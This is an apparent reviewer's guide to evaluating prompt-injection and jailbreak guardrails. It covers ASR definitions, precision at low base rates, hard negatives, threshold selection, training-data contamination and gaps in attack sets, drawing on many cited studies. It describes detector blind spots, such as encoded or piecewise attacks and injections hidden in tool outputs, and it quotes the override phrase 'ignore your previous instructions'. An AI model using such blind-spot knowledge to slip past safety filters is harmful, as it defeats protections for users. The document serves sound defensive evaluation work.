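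A reviewer can test a conceptual paper by deleting every sentence that claims an effect and checking whether what remains is worth publishing. The firewall paper would keep its threat model, its five layers, its list of possible actions and its account of when to apply them during a request. The authors could keep the table of attacks under a caption such as "attacks each layer is meant to address", and state in the conclusion that they have not yet tested whether the firewall reduces harm. Many readers will see only the abstract and conclusion, so these small edits should appear there as well as in a paragraph on limitations.

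Even after a paper's claim is reworded, a reviewer can criticise the design without asking for experiments. The design has to be consistent and specific enough to build. The firewall paper describes five layers in its body but four in its conclusion, which omits the access layer. It also calls the context layer the main challenge and says that detection there often requires another LLM or a specialised model, but it does not specify that model or how it would decide, so an engineer would learn least about the hardest part of the system.

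### A good number for a different claim

An experiment in Liu and colleagues' survey of RAG defences shows how a paper can report a perfect result without showing what it claims. The experiment used 192 documents from Wikipedia and scientific papers. People wrote three questions about facts in each document, and the attacker never saw these questions. The guardrail was an output filter that removes any sequence of eight tokens (words or parts of words) that matches a protected document. The filter standardizes the text first, so an attacker cannot hide a match by having the model put separators between the words.

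The attacker was a program that could send three queries and read each reply, including refusals and redactions, before choosing the next query. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in the 40 cases where the system had retrieved the document the attacker wanted.

| Outcome after three queries | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker obtains a 20-token passage word for word | 72.5% | 0.0% |
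| Hidden facts recovered | 60.0% | 48.3% |
| Source document identified from the reply | 25.0% | 42.5% |

The result supports the claim that the filter stops word-for-word copying, but refutes the claim that it keeps the documents confidential, because the attacker still recovered almost half of the facts. Even the drop in recovered facts from 60.0% to 48.3% is uncertain, because with only 40 cases the 95% intervals run from 46% to 73% without the filter and from 37% to 61% with it. The apparent rise in identified sources is uncertain for the same reason.

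The 0.0% follows almost entirely from the way the filter works, because a reply with no matching sequence of eight tokens cannot contain a matching sequence of twenty. This holds only within a single reply. Liu and colleagues also tested an attacker who requested a document in pieces over four turns. Among the cases in which this attack worked without the filter, the filter failed to prevent the copying of a 20-token passage in 2.6% on one model and 7.7% on another. A version that tracked the whole session reduced both figures to zero.

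The number of queries mattered even more. With the filter on, the attacker had recovered 3.3% of the facts after one query, 5.0% after two and 48.3% after three. A paper that allowed its attacker only one query could have accurately reported almost no copying and almost no leakage.

The filter still seems to help against less persistent requests. In a separate check, people compared replies with their sources and judged how much of the content came through. With the filter on, the share of replies that revealed a substantial amount fell from 33.3% to zero on Qwen3-8B and from 66.7% to 38.9% on Phi-4-14B, a larger model. Each group had only 18 replies.

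Liu and colleagues also provide a format that reviewers could borrow. For each defence in the experiment, they list the exact claim, the evidence that would bear on it, and what that evidence does not establish. For this filter, they claim only that no released reply contains a matching eight-token sequence. They list facts, paraphrases and the identity of the source as not established.

### What counts as a successful attack

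The different meanings of ASR that Liu and colleagues found can produce very different figures for the same system, as Yin's experiment shows. With the confirmation gate and checker in place, the model proposed the harmful action in 49.7% of attacks, and they stopped it every time. Yin counts an attack as successful only if the action is carried out and changes something, such as an account balance, so the ASR is zero. Counting proposals instead would give an ASR of about 50%. Both figures are legitimate, since the higher one measures how easily attackers can manipulate the model and the lower one measures whether they get what they want.

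*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that act in a physical or simulated environment, avoids the ambiguity by using two names. The bypass rate is the share of unsafe episodes in which the guardrail never intervenes. The hazard success rate is the share in which the environment ends up in the state the attacker wanted. The hazard success rate is usually lower, since not every miss leads to harm. A guardrail paper that reports the bypass rate as its attack success rate (ASR) will tend to overstate the remaining harm, and its figure can't be meaningfully compared with another paper's hazard success rate.

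Different ways of detecting the same event can also produce different rates. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied several common scoring methods. One counts any reply as a success if it contains none of 37 stock refusal phrases, so a nonsense reply would count. Another asks an LLM to rate harm from 1 to 5 and counts a score of 3 or more as a success. An evaluator that looks for toxic language flagged 3 of 1,040 replies to one automated attack and missed all 48 labelled successful, because harmful instructions are usually written in polite, ordinary prose.

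Finally, the system a paper tests may not be the one its claim is about. Xin, Chen and colleagues point out in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* that earlier jailbreak studies tested models without the filters they are usually deployed with. A high ASR from such a study can serve as a no-guardrail baseline, but it does not show how exposed users of a filtered product are.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that the ASR is sensitive to how the tester configures the attack, even when the event, the scoring and the system are fixed. A reviewer who finds an ASR in the abstract should therefore look for a sentence in the methods that specifies what had to happen for an attack to count, in which system, after how many attempts and according to whom. If that sentence is missing, the authors can supply it with very little effort when asked, and their answer may change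 which of the five claims the number supports.

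## False alarms and the rarity of real attacks

A useless detector can look good if a paper reports only its false-positive rate (FPR) or only its detection rate. *PromptSleuth* (Wang, Zhang and Gu, 2025) tested eight defences against prompt injection on three increasingly difficult sets of prompts. On the middle set, a detector called Known-Answer had an FPR of 0.00 but missed every attack. On the hardest set, another detector, DataSentinel, caught 72% of the attacks but also flagged every harmless prompt.

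The same problem arises outside language models. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) warns against reporting only how many deepfake frauds a system prevents, and also asks for precision at a stated base rate. Precision matters because a detection rate and an FPR can both look excellent while most alarms are false.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Suppose a service receives N requests and a share π of them are attacks. A filter with detection rate D flags πDN attacks. If its FPR is F, it also flags (1 − π)FN harmless requests. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and N cancels out:

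precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

If 0.1% of a million requests are attacks, there are 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless requests. A filter with a 95% detection rate catches 950 of the attacks, and its precision then depends on its false positive rate (FPR).

| FPR | Attacks flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
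| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

Suppose the filter's developers test it on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless requests. At an FPR of 1%, it flags 950 attacks and 10 harmless requests, so they can truthfully report a precision of 99%. That figure would hold in a service where half of all requests are attacks. In the service above, the same filter at the same threshold would raise about ten false alarms for every attack it caught.

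Even if the filter caught all 1,000 attacks, precision at an FPR of 1% would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing the FPR to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 48.7%. As a rule of thumb, about half of a good detector's flags are correct when its FPR roughly equals the base rate. A reviewer can therefore compare the FPR with the base rate to judge quickly whether 1% or 2% is actually low.

Axelsson had already made this argument in 2000 about software that detects intruders on computer networks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare intrusions are.

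A low miss rate does not show that most of a detector's flags are correct. That share is the detector's precision, which also depends on its false positive rate (FPR) and on how common attacks are. In *PromptSleuth*, Wang and colleagues conclude from their detector's low miss rate that its flags are "almost always correct". With GPT-5-mini as the underlying model, the detector had an FPR of 0.08% on their own benchmark and 2.4% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks. If one request in a thousand were an attack, its precision would be about 56% at the first rate and 4% at the second.

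Authors usually don't know the base rate their filter will face, so it would be unfair to demand that they report it. They can report D and F at one threshold and calculate precision for several plausible base rates. A company that knows the base rate in its own traffic can then use that value for π in the formula.

### Precision when attacks are rare

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) did this calculation for two prompt-injection detectors they had trained, both based on small language models. Each had an F1 score above 0.98 on a test set in which just over half of the prompts were attacks. The table gives the precision of each at lower base rates.

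| Share of requests that are attacks | DeBERTa detector | DistilBERT detector |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.893 | 0.813 |
| 1% | 0.431 | 0.284 |
| 0.1% | 0.070 | 0.038 |

The two detectors and their thresholds are the same in every row. At the lowest base rate, the better detector raises about 13 false alarms for each attack it catches, although it flags only about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

Detecting hijacked agents raises the same difficulty. An agent hijacked by a prompt injection has to act through its tools, so some detectors look for signs of hijacking in the record of its tool calls. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of such detectors. Where a test set mixed attacks or other anomalies with normal sessions, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of it, and none of the evaluations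 varied that share.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran their own tests. One of their detectors, a simple statistical model that looks at which tools an agent called and how it behaved, had an AUC of 0.879. It flagged 77% of the hijacked sessions and 19% of the normal ones. If half of all sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 80%. If 2% were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, and a security team would get 203 alerts for every 1,000 sessions, about 188 of them false. The AUC is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the base rate.

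More capable detectors do better, but not reliably. Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta that asks an LLM whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. With an open Llama model as the judge, it had an AUC of 0.930 on recorded AgentDojo runs but a precision of only 0.096 at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, precision rose to 0.320 on those runs but was only 0.054 on a second benchmark, AgentDrift.

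The 2% and the base rates in the *PIDS-Bench* table are assumptions. Neither study observed live traffic. Both calculations also rely on a detector having the same error rates in use as in the test. Whether it does depends heavily on what kind of harmless items the test contains.

### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a harmless item that looks like an attack, such as a security trainer's question about why the phrase "ignore your previous instructions" is dangerous. A test without hard negatives can give a false positive rate (FPR) much lower than the rate some users will experience.

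The simple detector from Abbasi and colleagues' study flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions and 39% of hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, its precision is 0.117 if all the harmless sessions are ordinary and 0.039 if all are hard negatives. The figure of 0.076 comes from a mixture in which 27% of the harmless sessions were hard negatives. The choice of harmless sessions therefore changes precision threefold, even when the detector, threshold and base rate stay the same. A paper that reports one FPR should say what the harmless items were, and preferably give a separate rate for each kind.

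Shire and Kim found an even larger difference. They took 872 harmless prompts on security and related subjects from public collections, and added 600 that people wrote to resemble attacks. Their DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31% of the public security-related prompts and 48% of those written to resemble attacks. A simple list of suspicious keywords and patterns caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test but flagged 23% of the hard negatives.

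No threshold solved the problem. Among the thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false positive rate on the public security-related prompts averaged 22.6% over five training runs. In the run that Shire and Kim examined most closely, the detector gave about a third of the hard negatives a score of 0.9 or more out of 1, so it misclassified these harmless prompts as attacks with high confidence.

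They then added 419 specially written hard negatives to the training data. The FPR fell from 48% to 0.1% on the specially written test prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones. When a paper reports a fix for false alarms and the same people wrote the hard negatives for both training and testing, the result may show only that the detector learned their style. Prompts that somebody else wrote for another purpose make a better test.

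Shire and Kim say that their stress tests do not predict how often a detector would block people in practice, which depends on how common security-related prompts are. If these made up 5% of harmless traffic, for example, the DeBERTa detector's overall false positive rate would be about 2.7% instead of 1.2%. Most users would notice no difference, but the company's own security staff might have almost a third of their questions blocked.

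The harmless items can also be too easy to tell apart from attacks. In AgentDrift, a computer-generated benchmark, each kind of session has its own template. A model that only counts words and word pairs flagged none of the harmless sessions and caught 76% of the attacks. When trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo, it did hardly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.520. When a paper reports an FPR of zero, a reviewer should ask whether the harmless items differ from the attacks in other ways, such as length, source or formatting.

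### Choosing the threshold

Raising a detector's threshold to reduce false alarms can more than halve its detection rate. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) re-tested PromptGuard, Meta's prompt-injection detector. At the default threshold, it caught 22.8% of attacks with an FPR of 2.9%. Raising the threshold reduced the detection rate to 12.8% at an FPR of about 1%, and to 9.4% at an FPR of 0.1%. Meta had reported a detection rate of 71% at an FPR of 1%.

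The gap shows that a detection rate at a low FPR may not carry over to someone else's data. It does not show that Meta misreported its result, because the two tests used different data. Jacob and colleagues also counted only the inputs that PromptGuard labelled as injections, though it is also meant to detect jailbreaks. They were presenting a competing detector, which caught 94.8% of attacks at an FPR of 1% and 65.3% at 0.1%. Meta has since released a second version of PromptGuard.

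It also shows why papers should compare detectors at the same FPR. PromptGuard had a higher AUC than another detector, InjecGuard (0.874 against 0.765), but InjecGuard caught more attacks at an FPR of 1% (20.4% against 12.8%). At an FPR of 0.1%, PromptGuard caught more (9.4% against 6.6%). In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) separate two questions that such results can confuse: whether a detector ranks attacks above harmless prompts, and whether it makes acceptable decisions about what to block. A paper about a blocking filter needs to answer the second question.

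A sound way to choose a threshold is to start with the number of false alarms the service can tolerate. If it handles a million requests a day and can accept 1,000 wrongful blocks, the target FPR is about 0.1%. The developers need separate data sets for training, validation and testing. After training the detector, they run it on the harmless items in the validation set and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of those items exceed. They then run the detector once on the test set with that threshold and report the detection rate and FPR.

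The validation set has to be large for this to work. With only 1,000 harmless items, a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1% would depend on a single item. The harmless items should also resemble the traffic the filter will screen, including its hard negatives.

Fixing the threshold before the test matters because a threshold chosen on the test set is fitted to the chance features of that data. The FPR then matches the target because the developers adjusted the threshold until it did, so the test cannot show whether the threshold would hold on new data. Jacob and colleagues set their thresholds on the evaluation data, but they write that they should have used the validation set and recommend that others do. With about 24,000 items in their evaluation, the effect may be small at an FPR of 1%, but it is likely to be greater at 0.05%, where very few harmless items determine the threshold.

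Reviewers should also check how the threshold was chosen. Shire and Kim picked the threshold with the highest F1 on validation data in which about half of the prompts were attacks. That rule weighs false alarms as if attacks were common, so it suits a test set better than a service. It also gave thresholds ranging from 0.01 to 0.904 over five training runs of the same DeBERTa detector. The runs performed about equally well, so the variation did little harm, but it means that a reader learns almost nothing from "we used a threshold of 0.5" without the rule, the data and the resulting rates.

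Even a properly chosen threshold can fail when conditions change. Abbasi and colleagues set theirs on training data to catch 80% of the attacks. On the test set, a detector that reads the sequence of tool calls caught 68%, with an FPR of 4.5%. When they hid the names of all the tools, to imitate a company whose agents use tools the detector has never seen, the FPR at the same threshold rose to 73.7%. A test set with familiar tools would not have revealed this. Authors who recommend a threshold should advise readers to check it on their own traffic before letting it block anything.

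### What false alarms cost users

Even a 1% FPR can cause frequent interruptions. If errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless requests a day has about a 39% chance of at least one wrongful block that day. An agent that makes 100 harmless tool calls to finish a job, each checked at the same FPR, has about a 63% chance of at least one interruption. Papers on tool-call checkers should therefore report how many harmless tasks the guardrail interrupts as well as how many harmless calls it flags.

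Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, consider two ways a guardrail can make a system worse for users: it can reject harmless content, and it adds delay. The delay affects everyone, even people whose requests are never flagged. They tested commercial filters, open models and general-purpose LLMs on several sets of attacks and harmless prompts, and two of the commercial filters had opposite weaknesses. Microsoft's Azure filter scored a perfect 1.000 on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, but 0.010 on the SAGE attack set. Amazon's Bedrock filter scored 0.922 on those attacks, but 0.112 on a popular collection of harmless prompts that mostly ask a chatbot to play a role.

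These scores are weighted F1 scores, which make false alarms look rarer than they are. If every item in a set is harmless, the weighted F1 depends only on the share r that the filter lets through, and equals 2r / (1 + r). Bedrock's 0.112 therefore means it passed only about 6% of the role-playing prompts. Its 0.938 on the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones corresponds to an FPR of nearly 12%, about twice the 6% that the score might suggest. Reporting the FPR directly would have been clearer.

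The title refers to a hypothesis that letting less harm through must make a guardrail less useful or less convenient. This is close to true by definition for a single detector with an adjustable threshold, but much less convincing as a law about all guardrails. In the study's own results, giving Gemini 2.0 Flash a more detailed moderation prompt raised its score on all five sets of attacks and hardly changed its scores on the harmless sets. The average delay rose on the attack sets but fell on the harmless ones. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error, so a reviewer should not accept "there is always a trade-off" as an excuse for a high FPR.

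Kumar and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, whose own filter does well in their comparison. That is a good reason to want someone else to replicate the results, though not to dismiss them.

### When missed harm matters more

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) argue that missing harmful content is a greater risk than flagging safe content. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, they compared 14 filters for harmful text on 79,331 samples and ranked them by recall (the detection rate). Their concern is reasonable, because one filter from OpenAI missed 75% of the harmful samples, and no level of precision would make up for that if the filter were a service's main protection.

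Their argument is strongest when a false alarm does little harm. If a flagged message goes to a human reviewer instead of being blocked, the user may never notice. Akinrele and Gowda describe a similar arrangement, in which the detector passes uncertain cases to a person or to a more expensive model. But whether human review is practical depends on the FPR. In the million-request example, an FPR of 1% produces 10,940 flags. If those requests arrive in one day and each flag takes two minutes to check, the reviewers need about 365 hours, or 46 people working eight-hour shifts. At an FPR of 0.1%, they need 65 hours.

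Detection should also come first when a missed attack would do severe harm. On a million requests with 1,000 attacks, moving Jacob and colleagues' detector from an FPR of 0.1% to 1% would catch 295 more attacks and block about 9,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 30 for each additional attack caught. The change is worthwhile if a missed attack does more than 30 times as much damage as a wrongful block. That is easily true of an injection that empties a bank account, but not of one that adds a silly joke to a summary. A precision of 8.7% can therefore be acceptable, but readers cannot make this comparison without the FPR at both settings.

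A program that flagged every sample would have 100% recall, so ranking by recall alone would put it first among Harsh and colleagues' filters. Because 54.7% of the samples are harmful, its precision would be 54.7% and its F1 about 0.71, which is higher than the F1 of eight of the 14 real filters.

The filter that did come first, Qwen Guard from Alibaba, had a recall of 84.0% and a precision of 68.8%. Harsh and colleagues do not list FPRs, but their chart of correct and incorrect decisions shows that Qwen Guard flagged 20.9 of every 45.3 safe samples, an FPR of about 46%. At a base rate of 1%, fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct. This FPR probably overstates how often the filter would block ordinary users. All the safe samples come from one collection of texts chosen to study toxic language and were classed as safe using an automatic toxicity score, so many may be borderline. These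 samples may resemble a queue of messages that users have already reported, but not a chatbot's general traffic.

Qwen Guard's first place also depends on a choice of setting. It sorts text into safe, unsafe and controversial, and Harsh and colleagues counted controversial as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have lowered recall from 84% to 46.8% and put the filter in tenth place. It would also have lowered the FPR from 46% to about 7%, an estimate derived from the precision they give for that setting. Harsh and colleagues consider the higher recall worth the extra false alarms in safety-critical uses. People running a homework helper might reasonably choose differently from those running a hospital, and both groups would need the FPR at each setting to decide.

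## Whether the attack set is a fair test

A detector can catch nearly every attack in one collection and almost none in another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for three released prompt-injection detectors on one public dataset, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%, then tested them on other collections at the same thresholds. The share of attacks they missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On average, the detectors gave the missed attacks a probability of 1% or less of being attacks, so a slightly lower threshold would not have caught most of them.

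A detection rate is therefore only as informative as the attack set, the collection of attacks used in the test. A reviewer can ask four questions about it, in this order:

1. Where did the attacks come from?
2. Did the training data of the guardrail, or of the model underneath it, include these attacks or near-copies of them?
3. Which kinds of attack does the paper's claim cover but the test leave out?
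4. Could the attacker respond to the guardrail?

### Where the attacks came from

Many papers take their attacks from public collections. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) argues that these collections rely on old, repetitive templates that many detectors already recognise. Collections from hacking competitions have a different bias, because the players were trying to win a game, often by making a model print a set phrase, rather than steal anything. The harmless prompts in public collections also tend to be greetings and simple factual questions, which even a crude keyword filter lets through.

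Le and colleagues, who work for Singapore's government technology agency, built their own test set of 770 harmless prompts from real conversations with public-service chatbots and 159 attacks that GPT-4o wrote and refined automatically. Using real harmless prompts is a clear improvement, but a single model wrote all the attacks with a single method, so the 86.8% detection rate of the filter they deployed may not hold for attacks that people write. For the harmless part of the test, the team picked workflow commands that resemble attacks. They also wrote the filter's instructions, which tell it to treat workflow commands as harmless. A test set assembled by outsiders would have been a stricter check.

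An attack set can contain many prompts but little variety. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), an evaluation of jailbreak detectors, reports that the prompts in one released set all share the same underlying request and differ mainly in the text added to it. The evaluation used 850 different requests instead.

Too little variety in an attack set can change a paper's conclusion. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025) re-tested two defences, StruQ and SecAlign, whose developers had tested them mainly with one injected instruction, to print a fixed phrase. Both defences retrain the model, so they are not guardrails, but a guardrail paper can have the same fault. The developers had reported success scores for automated attacks of 0.04 against StruQ and 0 against SecAlign, on a scale from 0 to 1. With varied instructions, attacks of the same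 type scored 0.80 against StruQ and 0.24 against SecAlign on one benchmark, and 0.88 and 0.72 on another. These tests used only 50 and 25 cases, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. A reviewer should ask how many distinct requests and methods an attack set contains, as well as how many prompts.

### Near-copies in the training data

Contamination means that test items, or close variants of them, were in the training data. It often happens by accident when researchers shuffle one collection of prompts and set some aside for testing. If the collection came from templates, many test prompts will have near-duplicates in the training set.

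In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a detector on prompts made from templates and tested it on a random tenth of the same pool. The detector scored 100% in all three runs, but 70.1% of the test prompts opened with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi kept three kinds of attack out of the training data in a second test, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

The perfect score probably came mainly from testing on the same kinds of attack used in training, rather than from the near-duplicates. Akhi's second test also included attacks of familiar kinds, with wording and documents that did not appear in training. When Akhi repeated the runs, the detector caught all of these and missed only attacks of the three new kinds. The new kinds made up 488 of the 811 attacks in the second test, and the 25-point drop in accuracy would have been smaller with fewer of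 them.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Researchers often combine several datasets and use cross-validation. In five-fold cross-validation, they shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Every dataset then contributes prompts to both training and testing.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing prevents this. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied it to 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two of the datasets came from the same password-guessing game, so Fomin merged them, which left 17. The procedure has five steps:

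1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train the detector on the other 16.
3. Use it to score every prompt in the dataset that was set aside.
4. Repeat with a newly trained detector until each dataset has been set aside once.
5. Report the accuracy on each dataset, and pool all the scores to calculate one AUC.

The detector was a simple classifier reading an LLM's activations, the numbers the LLM computes internally as it processes a prompt. With Llama-3.1-8B as the LLM, the AUC was 0.996 under five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. The chance that the detector ranked a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase. Across four LLMs, the AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

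Pooling may account for some of the drop. The final AUC is calculated from the pooled scores of 17 separately trained detectors, and a score of 0.7 from one may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. But accuracy on individual datasets, which involves no pooling, also fell. The table covers the six datasets that came with an official test set.

| Dataset | Accuracy with the dataset's own training prompts | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
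|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. The large differences show how much a detector's accuracy can depend on whether it was trained on prompts from the same source.

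### Learning the source instead of the attack

Under ordinary cross-validation, a detector can score well by learning to recognise which dataset a prompt came from. This is easiest when a dataset is all malicious or all harmless. Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only harmless ones. The Mosscap prompts, for example, are all attacks, and each comes with the same system message about a secret password. The Enron prompts are all harmless emails from a company's archive. A detector that learned to flag the password message and pass the emails would classify both datasets correctly without learning anything about attacks in general.

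By Fomin's counts, a program that used only this shortcut, always guessing the more common label in each prompt's dataset, would be right about 90% of the time. The real detector averaged 81.8% on datasets left out of its training. A prompt's dataset is also easy to recognise. Fomin trained a classifier to identify it from the same activations that the detector used, and the classifier was right 89.1% of the time, or 96.6% with another representation of the activations.

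This does not prove that the detector took the shortcut. Fomin identified 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, but removing them hardly changed the AUC, and Fomin does not claim that such features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including rebalancing the data, also failed to close it. Accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, so a reviewer should ask for leave-one-dataset-out results even if every dataset in the paper is mixed.

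Leaving out one dataset at a time can still be too lenient a test when datasets resemble each other. Fomin tested a detector on two collections of plainly harmful requests. Average accuracy on the two was 71.1% when only one was left out of the training data at a time, but 44.6% when both were left out. An audit also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset. All of these were harmless, so the detector had trained on some of the harmless prompts in the datasets that were supposed to be new to it.

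Cost is a fair reason for not running the full test. Each round takes minutes with a simple classifier, but retraining a large model 17 times could be too expensive. In that case, authors could run only two or three rounds, each leaving out one of the most distinctive datasets.

### Detectors that someone else trained

A company that downloads a detector usually can't retrain it, so it has to find out what was in the training data or test the detector on material that could not have been included. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) did both for 15 detectors.

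Liu wanted to test the detectors on tool outputs, which make up most of what an agent reads. The agent benchmarks AgentDojo and τ-bench list the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without an LLM and recorded the outputs, which were harmless because no attacks had been planted yet. Liu then planted attacks in the data and reran the calls. Any output that changed contained an attack. The third test was BIPIA, a benchmark of instructions planted in emails, tables and answers about code. The table gives detection rates at an FPR of 1% for five of the detectors.

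| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard came first of the 15 on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Liu cites a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai that used BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard detects such attacks effectively. A company that relied on PIGuard to protect an agent could have been poorly protected. The 2.1% applies at a strict threshold. At its default threshold, PIGuard caught 73.1% of the AgentDojo attacks but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs.

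PIGuard's developers have published its training data, so Liu could search it for the opening characters of every BIPIA attack and document. The data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in BIPIA's training half, but none from the test half, which alone produced the 95.1% score. The developers therefore followed standard practice, and copied attacks do not explain the score. Liu attributes it to the two halves sharing a generator and the same kinds of document.

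Liu's τ-bench attacks used 62 instructions from another benchmark, and PIGuard's training data contained 53 of them as short prompts. When the attacks appeared inside tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those that used the 53 instructions and 55.8% of those that used the other nine. Training on an attack's text did not help PIGuard catch it when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and Liu found no overlap between its training data and any of the benchmarks. The finding that the form of the input matters more than the wording of the attack is plausible but needs more cases, because nine instructions are a small comparison group and only two of the 15 detectors had enough public information to audit.

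Searches for exact text also miss paraphrases and translations. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its latest open models, describes a broader search that compared each training sample with every question in 30 general benchmarks. The developers removed 20,671 samples related to 1,808 questions (about 6% of the total) from 22 of the benchmarks. The result shows that contamination gets into training data even when developers are looking for it, although these benchmarks were not attack sets.

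Most guardrail authors start from a model that another company trained, and they cannot search its training data. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) write in *Gate AI*, a report on their own company's detector, that well-known public attack sets "almost certainly" appear in the pretraining data of any detector built on a modern language model. Authors can partly address this by checking whether the model's training data ends before the attack set was released. Liu also used Llama-3.1-8B as a detector by asking it whether each tool output contained an attack. The model's training data ends six months before AgentDojo was released, so it could not have memorised that benchmark, and it still caught 55.3% of the attacks at an FPR of 1%.

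### Ten guardrails and 145 new prompts

Writing new attacks is another way to avoid contamination, but a drop in accuracy on new prompts can have several causes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. The paper reports separate results for public and new prompts for nine of the guardrails, and all nine were less accurate on the new ones. Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% for Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, and from 51.1% to 24.8% for LlamaGuard-3-8B.

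Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will be right about most harmless prompts, so it will score much higher on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B passed 97.3% of harmless prompts over the whole test and caught only 21.8% of harmful ones. With those same rates on both sets, its accuracy would have been about 51% on the public prompts and 27% on the new ones. The mix of prompts accounts for nearly all of its 26-point drop in accuracy.

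By the same calculation, the difference in mix accounts for only about three points of Qwen3Guard's 57-point drop. Young's figures imply that the model caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the new ones.

Young suggests that contamination could be the reason but acknowledges that the paper cannot prove it. Young also wrote many of the new prompts to sound like ordinary business or research questions, which makes them harder to recognise as attacks whether or not they were in a guardrail's training data. Some may not be harmful. One example in the paper asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and a guardrail could reasonably allow that. To separate novelty from difficulty, somebody would have to write new prompts in the style of the old ones and see whether accuracy still fell.

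Detection rate and FPR on new prompts are more useful to anyone choosing a guardrail than the drop in accuracy between old and new prompts, which Young recommends as the main measure. Judging by the drop would reward a guardrail that was equally inaccurate on both sets, and one that classified prompts by coin flip would have no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, but its accuracy was only 56.2% on the old prompts and 49.7% on the new ones.

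### Kinds of attack that are missing

A single average can hide the fact that a guardrail usually misses one kind of attack. Of the three kinds that Akhi left out of the training data, the detector caught 88.1% of attacks split into pieces but only 18.2% of attacks in encoded text. The third kind, attacks in other languages, had only eight examples, too few to judge. Authors should report results for each kind separately, with the number of examples.

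A reviewer can find missing attacks by listing the threats that the paper's introduction describes and checking the test for each one. A paper about agents that read email should include attacks inside emails, and a paper about a service for customers in twenty countries should include attacks in languages other than English. Testing an attack in a different setting isn't a substitute, as PIGuard's results with familiar instructions inside tool outputs show.

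Researchers sometimes disagree about what belongs in an attack set. BIPIA includes planted instructions to do something harmless that is unrelated to the user's request. Of the detectors that Liu broke down by kind of attack, only PIGuard caught more than 39% of these, and Liu counts those that get through as misses. Biswas left out such instructions, including requests to recommend a book, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to ignore them. Either choice is defensible, since a company that wants its agent to obey only the user would count them, while one worried about theft might not. The choice affects the detection rate, so authors need to state it.

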